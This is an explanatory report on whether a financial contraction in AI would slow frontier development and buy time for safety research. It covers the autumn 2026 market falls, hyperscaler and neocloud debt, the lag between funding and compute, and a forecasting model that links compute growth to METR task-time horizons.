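# Would a market contraction slow the AI race and give safety research time to catch up?

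## What is the claim, and what does it depend on?

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Each wants to own a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Several also want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and then superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly everything.

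Competing is expensive, and the largest cost is compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Finished models use only part of it. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *If an AI financial bubble popped* (2025), a forum discussion. Much of the money comes from outside investors. 董 (2026), in *巨头喊减速，华尔街急了，谁捡漏？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single funding round and signed a $45 billion deal for compute with SpaceX. By comparison, OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion.

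Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Critics say AI capabilities are advancing faster than this research, and by September 2026 some of those critics held senior posts at AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These are expert judgements, not measurements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also warned in the article that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

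Companies expect their rivals to overtake them if they stop alone, and the US government has the same worry about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. A financial slump can therefore seem useful, since investors could withhold money without any company volunteering to stop or any government forcing one to.

### The four links

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked in a Vox newsletter what it would mean for AI safety if AI turned out to be a bit of a bust. The hopeful answer is a chain of four links:

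1. Markets fall, and companies spend less on frontier development as a result.
2. With less to spend, they improve their models more slowly.
3. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive later than they would have, counting every developer in the world and not just those that lost money.
4. Safety researchers use the added time to finish work that would otherwise have come too late.

A market contraction is a sustained fall in the money that investors, lenders and customers put into AI. A fall in share prices alone doesn't count, because shares can halve while that money keeps coming in. In that case, the first link in the argument fails. The delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the contraction.

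The chain fails if any link fails. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Links can also hold weakly. A large fall in share prices might lead to a small cut in spending and a delay of only a few weeks, in which case the claim would be true but of little use.

### How long a delay?

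In 2024, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that a 50% fall in AI share prices could "maybe" add a couple of years to his estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. (Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He gave no calculation, and elsewhere in the same essay he called the effect of lost investment "modest".

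One reader argued that he should expect more of a slowdown. The reader said AI advances because compute and algorithmic progress (improvements in methods that get the same capability from less compute) both grow exponentially. Both depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and the reader argued that a crash would break those trends. The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone, which nervous investors could hardly have held back because Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it.

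Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow capabilities a lot, but doubted that a share crash would cause one. First, hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have big revenues from other businesses and can keep spending when their shares drop. Second, past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so cuts made today might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader changed position after hearing the second argument. Todd thought the first had weakened since 2024, because companies now borrow for much more of their compute and hyperscalers spend more relative to what they earn.

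*Finance and AI timelines* (2025) describes a slowdown caused by a change in how companies spend their money. In a bear market, a long fall in share prices, investors stop tolerating losses, so companies move talent from building an AI that can do AI research, which earns nothing until it succeeds, to products such as automated customer service. As evidence that investors want ordinary profits, the essay pointed out that OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic, although Anthropic seemed to lead in coding. Investors were apparently paying for OpenAI's brand and its consumers. That gap has since vanished. By 董's figures, Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in 2026, against $852 billion for OpenAI. The argument about pressure for profit could still be right, but its main evidence no longer supports it.

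Others expect very little delay. In *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gave roughly a 25% chance that, at some point in the next few years, the Nasdaq share index would drop by 20% and stay down for six months. He wrote that most such drops "will not ultimately have much effect", though they would presumably slow progress slightly. In the comments, one reader could not see how expecting "at most modest effects on timelines" was consistent with the labs' need to raise huge sums for data centres and training data. Another answered that governments could pay instead. Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, also expects progress to survive a crash because, he argues, companies have mostly committed the funding for the next few years of building.

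Todd and Mowshowitz disagree less than it seems, because they have different events in mind. A halving of AI shares is a much bigger shock than a 20% fall in a broad index. An estimate that helps compare them comes from a commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay about large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The commenter estimated that by 2031 a burst bubble might leave the compute behind the largest models at as little as a third of what it would otherwise have been, against projected growth of 200 to 400 times. Steady growth on that scale over about six years multiplies compute by roughly 2.5 each year, so a threefold shortfall is a little over one year's growth. But the commenter also expects growth to flatten between 2029 and 2031, and a threefold gap that opened then would take far longer to close.

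### A crash as cause and a crash as evidence

Todd's figure is a change in his own estimate, and a crash can change an estimate in two ways. A reply in *If an AI financial bubble popped* distinguishes finance as an input to AGI from finance as an indicator of it. Money is an input because it pays for the work. It is an indicator because the amount investors put in is some evidence of how near AGI is, so a collapse would be a reason to think AGI is further off.

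How much time a crash gives safety research depends heavily on what causes the crash. If investors sell because they notice that AI has stalled, the capability was already going to be late. Safety researchers learn that they have longer than they thought, which helps them plan, but they would have had that time without the crash. The crash adds only whatever further delay the loss of money causes. If rising interest rates or a trade war frighten investors while models are still improving, the crash itself slows progress. The same can be true of a sell-off over disappointing revenue, because customers may be slow to adopt a technology even while it is advancing quickly.

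*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* relies only on the evidential reading. It argues that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble, so a bubble would mean that they are not and that there is more time to prepare. This inference is weak because, as the essay itself allows, AI could be completely transformational while the companies behind it fail to make enough money, for instance because free rival models a few months behind theirs hold prices down. Events have also counted against a stall in AI progress. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made major gains in science and coding, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

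When shares fell on 21 November 2026, the forum user Pretentious Penguin noted that striking news about AI and mathematics had come out the same day. The user's post, *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (2026), suggested that superintelligence might be one to five years away if investment keeps up, but that investors might for now be unwilling to pay for the compute. If so, the shortage of money would delay superintelligence without being evidence that AI progress had stalled.

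As the reply in *If an AI financial bubble popped* points out, anyone who treats a market collapse as evidence that AGI is further away must also treat the boom before it as evidence that AGI was closer.

### What catching up would take

Safety research will have caught up if its methods are adequate when a dangerous capability arrives, even if it still has less money and fewer papers than capability research. Suppose adequate methods would be ready G years after the capability. A contraction delays the capability by D years, but it may also set safety research back by S years, which makes the gap G − D + S. The contraction helps only if D is larger than S, and it closes the gap only if D − S is at least G. For example, if safety research is three years behind, a two-year delay in the capability that also sets safety research back six months leaves a gap of eighteen months. Nobody knows the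 real value of G, so even a partial reduction helps by raising the chance that there will be no gap.

Safety research therefore has to continue during the delay, and it has to be work that can be done early. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) includes the objection that safety work may be best done just before someone builds the risky system, or may be nearly useless long beforehand. If researchers need a model close to the dangerous one to study it, then S is close to D and the contraction has moved both dates by about the same amount. Grace does not endorse the objection. She thinks many of the reasons people give against slowing down are at least somewhat wrong, and she criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay.

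Some of today's safety research might not apply to what companies build after a long slump. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that research on current methods is more likely to be relevant if powerful AI arrives soon. A long delay would also prolong other risks that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. The paper concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others.

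### Contractions and chosen slowdowns

Grace counts a general decline in AI funding as one way of slowing AI, alongside moving effort away from riskier work and halting some kinds of work until they are safe. Only a decline in funding can happen without anybody intending it. In a contraction, investors pull out of whatever looks least profitable, which may include safety teams, and they can come back in any quarter. Governments or companies that choose to slow down can decide what stops, keep paying for safety research and check that their rivals have stopped too. For example, a report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the last stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Some proposals are milder. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories of a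 2026 open letter on pacing AI development want fast progress and object only to an explosive acceleration. A contraction comes with no agreement between states, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that China could benefit from a contraction in the long term.

Some campaigners hope to use a market contraction to bring about a deliberate slowdown. *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025) calls for using a crash to limit reckless scaling, when AI companies would be short of money and political influence. In this plan, the delay from lost funding matters less than the laws campaigners win in the meantime.

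Calls to slow AI development can also push markets down. The News International's *AI stocks crash as top lab CEOs demand emergency technology slowdown* (2026) reported that technology shares fell sharply across major Asian markets after the heads of leading labs called in September 2026 for a slowdown. The big North American cloud companies were still planning to raise their capital spending, the money that goes into data centres and chips, by 75% to 80%, and 董 could not find a lab that had stopped improving its models.

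## Does a market fall reach the money that pays for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has four sources of funding: cash that hyperscalers earn from their other businesses, bonds and loans, shares that AI labs sell to investors, and fees from customers. A fall in share prices affects each one in a different way and at a different speed. Autumn 2026 is the best test so far, because AI shares fell steeply and lenders grew warier within the same three months. By early December, some heavily indebted companies could no longer borrow on terms they would accept, but the largest companies were still planning record spending, and one lab had just completed the biggest stock-market listing in history.

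### The share falls of autumn 2026

Technology shares peaked in early October. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq-100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the loss partly to the biggest companies' newly published spending plans and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A larger fall came on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on new data centres. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% that day and closed 11.9% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

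Stocks recovered the following week, when shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose 24.7% in a day, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). The recovery didn't last, and at the worst point the S&P 500, a broader index, was more than 11% below its record and shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had nearly halved, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). By 1 December the S&P 500 was back within about 5% of its record. The Nasdaq Composite closed that day at 24,800, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That was above its 5 November close but still about 10% below its peak.

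Mowshowitz had expected most 20% falls lasting six months to have little effect, and this one had partly reversed within weeks. But the rebound is weak evidence that money for AI had become easier to get, because one of the main causes was Jensen Huang's surprise return as Nvidia's chief executive. Meanwhile, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt, which influences what every company pays to borrow, rose above 5%.

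### Cash from other businesses

A few large companies do most of the spending. For 2026, Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, expects up to $88 billion. The total is as much as $828 billion.

A lower share price does not directly reduce this money. A company receives money for its shares only when it sells new ones, and people keep searching the web and renting cloud storage while the Nasdaq falls. A market fall can still reduce AI funding more slowly, in two ways. If a recession accompanies the fall, advertisers and cloud customers cut back over several quarters. Shareholders can also press managers to spend less, and managers can revise their plans every three months when they report results.

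These companies have become more vulnerable to market pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, all five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets than their operations brought in. They have to cover the difference from savings, borrowing or new shares. Their reliance on debt, which made Todd less sure of his 2024 argument, has grown fast. Hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of debt a year from 2021 to 2024, then $121 billion in 2025, and were on course for about $170 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*.

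Even so, the sell-off did not lead analysts to expect a cut in capital spending. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that on the day of the 5 November fall, Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, said he now expected spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still thought the 2027 total should "easily exceed" $1 trillion. Morgan Stanley had been more bullish before the companies published their third-quarter results, forecasting about $1.4 trillion for six companies in 2027 against a consensus of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, as 高 reported in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

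A rise from $828 billion to $1 trillion would still be growth of about 20%, though that is far slower than the 75% to 80% that the big North American cloud companies planned for 2026. The comparison is rough because the forecasts don't all cover the same companies. Ives blamed the slowdown on politics, not a shortage of money. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never go ahead, and that up to 20% might face much longer waits for approval.

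### Bonds and loans

Credit responds fastest to a market fall, because lenders can change the interest rates they charge within days or refuse to lend at all. A company that has already sold a fixed-rate bond keeps paying the same interest, but on its next bond it has to offer the return investors can now get elsewhere.

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reported that new AI-related debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Mills credited the figures to the Financial Times, and they appear to come from the Morgan Stanley report that 高 described. But Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause rather than a retreat, and expected borrowing to pick up in the fourth quarter.

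June was the highest month of the year, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. AI borrowers raised $466 billion over the first nine months, or about $52 billion a month, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. September's total was still less than half the nine-month average, though one earlier month was even lower.

No AI company sold investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) in the United States in September, but riskier borrowers still found buyers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds, also known as junk bonds. This suggests that lenders had not simply become afraid, since they would then be expected to have stopped lending to the weakest borrowers first. Morgan Stanley's explanation was that the strongest companies had already borrowed heavily earlier in the year. It added that developers were struggling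 to get permits and electricity, and that higher interest rates were forcing some of them to renegotiate the terms of individual projects.

Borrowing did pick up. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, wrote that "gargantuan" new debt issuance had pushed bond prices down after late October. If the market estimate in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, it implies about $133 billion of new borrowing in October and November. The two estimates may count different kinds of debt, since a broader Federal Reserve measure had already passed $680 billion by October.

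Lenders had become much choosier, however. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. Banks including Santander and Jefferies had trouble selling on a loan of about $18 billion for a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. In September dealers quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026). A bank that sells at 90 cents loses a tenth of what it lent, so it has good reason to avoid similar loans. Investors had worries specific to this loan, including construction delays, uncertainty over the power supply and Oracle's rising debt. By the end of its 2026 financial year Oracle owed nearly $130 billion and had committed to a further $260 billion in leases on AI projects that had not yet begun, according to Fortune (2026).

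The squeeze was worst for neoclouds, newer companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. In mid-October the yield on a bond from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rose above 15%. The yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, cited a New York Times report that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance of CoreWeave missing its obligations. Others thought CoreWeave was a poor guide to the wider market. In *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, Ma (2026) quoted the strategist Dan Greenhaus, who called its unsecured debt "the riskier of the riskier AI buildout play". But Greenhaus expected more of the speculative builders to get into difficulty if interest rates kept rising.

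High bond yields changed how CoreWeave borrowed but did not make it build less, at least in 2026. Its November results showed debt of $46.9 billion and a quarterly interest bill of $846 million, about four times its operating income. Its finance chief told analysts that the parent company would sell no more unsecured bonds through 2027 at current yields, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. It planned instead to borrow against its customers' contracts at 7% to 7.5%, which would cost about $70 million to $75 million a year on $1 billion of debt, compared with $150 million at a yield of 15%. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and it raised its 2026 capital spending forecast to between $37 billion and $39 billion.

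### Share sales by the labs

AI labs raise money in large, infrequent rounds, so a market fall affects them only if they need cash while it lasts. Even then, a lab can raise the same amount at a lower valuation by selling a larger share of itself, which leaves existing owners with less of the company. A lab worth $1.5 trillion that wants to raise $81 billion has to sell about 5.4% of itself, or about 10.8% at half that valuation. The risk is that nobody will buy at any price the lab would accept.

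Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, two weeks after the 5 November sell-off. It priced them at $83 each, above its proposed range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks managing the listing then used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced a final total of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the listing price, alongside a separate private placement. The listing raised slightly more than the $90 billion fall in monthly AI borrowing between June and September.

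Anthropic is an unusually strong case, because its revenue had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and its free cash flow had just turned positive. Companies that build data centres for the labs had a harder time. Firmus, an AI cloud provider backed by Nvidia, shelved a listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, also put its listing on hold. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reported that SB Energy needed $174 billion of capital to fulfil $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and had not yet completed a data centre.

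A squeeze can therefore reach a lab that has plenty of cash, because the lab's compute arrives late if a builder can't borrow. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, another neocloud, separate from its deal with SpaceX. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can leave the contract if a major site in West Virginia falls behind schedule, and with $93.5 billion of new money it could try to rent elsewhere. OpenAI looks more exposed, since it depends on Oracle and SB Energy for large amounts of future compute and both had trouble raising money that autumn. OpenAI had not publicly lowered its ambitions. On 1 December a media report of its plans for higher revenue and investment helped lift AI shares, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026).

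### Fees from customers

Revenue is probably the slowest of the four to respond. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions won't stop because Nvidia's shares have fallen. Start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money might cut back within months, and a wider recession would affect many more customers. Neither effect showed in the autumn figures. CoreWeave's contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, while AI borrowing fell.

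In the long run, though, customers' fees have to justify all the other funding. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return, but it forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion. Companies can keep building this year despite the $4.9 trillion gap, because the bills fall due later, but lenders who come to expect that shortfall will stop funding the next round of construction. Mills reported that fast adopters were also cutting costs by turning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mills also cited Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, who said businesses may need a decade or two to redesign their work around AI.

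### Who can afford to stop

On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the heads of leading labs called for a slowdown, investors had to judge which companies a slowdown would hurt. Chipmakers' shares fell and neoclouds also came under pressure, but shares in three of the four biggest chip buyers rose.

| Company | Position | 14 September, morning | 5 November, close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Down more than 3% | Down 9.3% |
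| AMD | Sells chips | Down 5% to 6% | Down 17.3% |
| Alphabet | Buys chips | Up almost 2% | Down 2% to 4% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips | Up 1.6% | Down 2% to 4% |
| Meta | Buys chips | Up about 1.4% | Down 2% to 4% |
| Amazon | Buys chips | Down about 1.6% | Down 2% to 4% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, by Roytburg (2026). If AI progress slows, hyperscalers can cut capital spending by not adding data centres, without losing revenue from those they have, so their cash builds up. Luria compared this to Amazon, which had far more cash after it cut back on building warehouses following the pandemic. Nvidia and CoreWeave can't do this, because their revenue comes from other companies' spending on compute. One morning's prices are weak evidence, and oil prices and interest-rate fears were also moving markets that day. But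 the larger falls in November had a similar pattern, with hyperscalers losing much less than chipmakers or CoreWeave, which fell 9.8%.

In Luria's account, progress also slows before spending falls, which is the opposite order from the claim that a crash slows AI. Still, hyperscalers that can profit from stopping their spending don't need a crisis to do so. Pressure from shareholders who want cash back might be enough.

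Some hyperscalers have also passed much of the risk to others. For its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Meta set up a venture and kept a 20% stake, while funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%. A financing vehicle named Beignet borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90% of the project's value, and Meta's rent helps to repay the lenders. Only about $1.12 is available for every $1 due to them. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If it leaves, the site goes up for sale, and Meta has to cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. A second Meta data centre, in Texas, has a similar structure.

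Schmedders, a finance professor, argues that these arrangements could turn a cut in one company's plans into a wider credit crisis, even if nobody defaults. Investors who believe they hold a mixture of shares, bonds and private loans may have several bets on the same few customers. The rating agency S&P gave Meta and the bonds behind both data centres a negative outlook at the same time. CoreWeave has a similar weakness, because Microsoft provided about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025 and one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 offers some protection, but less in a slump that also hits Nvidia.

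The largest shock to AI funding might begin with hyperscalers deciding to slow their spending, with share prices falling afterwards. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that many borrowers in the supply chain could struggle to repay their debts if hyperscalers did this.

### The lag between money and compute

Any funding cut takes time to affect the labs' computing power. A developer has to raise money, secure a site and electricity, order chips, build the data center and install the equipment before anyone can train a model there. Chips ordered before a crash keep arriving after it.

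A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute and has ordered 60 more in each of the past two years, with a two-year wait for delivery. If investors get scared and the company halves its new orders to 30 units a year, its compute still grows to 160 units after one year and 220 after two, as it would have without the cut. It falls behind only in the third year, with 250 units instead of 280. These figures ignore old chips wearing out. The two-year wait matches Todd's guess about the lag, which he did not support with a measurement.

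The lag also makes a downward spiral less likely. In such a spiral, less investment leads to weaker models, which put off more investors. If models keep improving for two years after a cut in investment, the spiral may not start, which is why the reader who debated the point with Todd became less worried about it.

How much growth is already secure depends on how far each project has got. Chips in a working data centre are safe from a credit squeeze unless their owner fails, and even then a buyer could keep them running. Signed contracts are the next most secure. EconoTimes reported Federal Reserve data showing more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Builders can borrow against such promises, but customers can withdraw from some of them. Meta, for example, has exit options every four years, and Anthropic has an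 escape clause with Nscale.

Projects that still need most of their funding are the least certain. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned data centres, according to its chief executive. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated in October that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline was credible. Todd's argument is strongest for equipment that companies have already paid for. Because companies now rely more on debt, more of the future build-out depends on loans that no lender has yet agreed to make.

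If the lag is about two years, order cancellations in autumn 2026 would reduce the supply of compute from late 2028. Models released in 2027 will have trained largely on chips ordered before the sell-off, so steady progress that year would not show that the squeeze had no effect.

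## How much would AI progress slow if computing power grew more slowly?

A funding cut takes a while to slow the growth of a lab's compute. For example, lenders have already agreed to pay for chips that Anthropic should keep receiving until about summer 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). How much progress slows after that depends on what limits AI research. If compute is the limit, progress should slow roughly in step with compute growth. If research labour is the limit, a lab can keep finding better methods with the chips it has, and AI systems now supply some of that labour.

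### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress if compute is the limit. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times human experts on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The experts start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour horizon is closer to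 two hours of a new hire's work than of an experienced employee's.

The model uses these symbols:

- Y is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is the compute a lab uses to train models, E is the compute it uses for experiments, and R is the two added together.
- A is the level of algorithmic progress, as a multiplier on training compute. If new methods get the same result from half the compute, A doubles.
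- F is the function that turns "effective compute", A × C, into a time horizon.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly extra experiments speed up the discovery of new methods, and β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both are above zero.
- t is time, in years.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is a standard one from the economics of ideas, and gives the speed at which methods improve (∝ means "is proportional to"):

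dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This shrinks as A rises, so a lab that runs the same amount of experiments every year finds smaller and smaller percentage gains. To keep the percentage steady, the lab has to increase its experiments fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Writing g for a growth rate, that steady state is:

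g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

These growth rates are on a logarithmic scale. Compute that quadruples every year grows twice as fast on this scale as compute that doubles every year, because quadrupling is doubling twice.

One more symbol, γ (gamma), is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. The horizon therefore grows at γ × (g(C) + g(A)). If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, both grow as fast as R does, and the result is:

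g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ is constant, since a changing γ would have changed one of those rates. If γ is constant, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

Their rough estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β give a multiplier on g(R) of about 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, the time horizon then doubles about every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If it only doubles every year, the time horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

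A contraction wouldn't have to be severe to cause a slowdown of that size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If companies then held their spending on chips at the 2025 level, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. In logarithmic terms, that is 57% and 43% of the earlier growth rate, or about half over the two years.

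A lab that rents all its compute would fare worse on a frozen budget, because it has to pay for its whole stock every year, not just for additions. If rents fell only in line with the cost of chips, the lab could afford 30% more compute each year, about a fifth of its growth rate when compute was quadrupling. A glut of chips might push rents down further and let the lab rent more.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

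If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales when the training methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share training methods. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

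The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction errors), R² rose to 0.949.

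They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. It covers only two families, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Because the test holds methods fixed, it also can't check the second equation, in which experiments produce better methods. A contraction would affect progress partly through that process.

### Turning a slowdown into a delay

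Suppose progress runs at a fraction f of its usual pace for L months. In that time, a lab makes only f × L months' worth of normal progress. Any milestone it reaches after the slowdown therefore arrives late by:

L − (f × L) = L(1 − f) months

With a seven-month doubling time, a milestone four doublings away normally takes 28 months. If progress runs at half its normal pace for the first 24 months, those months bring only 12 months' worth of progress. The remaining 16 months' worth takes 16 months at normal pace, so the milestone arrives after 40 months, 12 months late. This calculation assumes that progress returns to its old pace. A faster rebound would recover some of the lost time.

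The delay can't be longer than the slowdown unless a lab loses progress it had already made. The delay of a couple of years that Todd suggested would require four years at half pace, or two years without any progress.

AI models' time horizons now double in less than seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The trend since 2024 is based on fewer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, close to the trend since 2023.

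If doublings take four months, a milestone four doublings away normally takes 16 months to reach. If progress runs at half speed for the first two years, it takes 28 months. The delay is still 12 months, but 12 months of normal progress now include three doublings, compared with fewer than two at the older rate, so the same delay postpones more capability growth.

The horizons have become harder to measure. METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

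### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue indefinitely.

On this forecast, AI will first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggested. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

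More distant milestones are delayed longer because the slowdown is permanent. If progress drops to a third of its usual pace, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, and one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six. AI systems reach 80% reliability on a given length of task later than they reach 50%, so more of the work falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further, since each additional gain needs a larger increase in compute. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

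These long delays are a poor guide to what a market contraction would do. A contraction that ends can delay a milestone by at most its own length, however hard the milestone is. The forecast also compares OpenAI's own plans with a continuation of the old trend, and neither scenario includes a crash. Epoch AI likewise expects compute growth at the leading labs to slow within a few years, because once they use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year. Some of the slowdown that people might later blame on a crash would therefore have happened without one.

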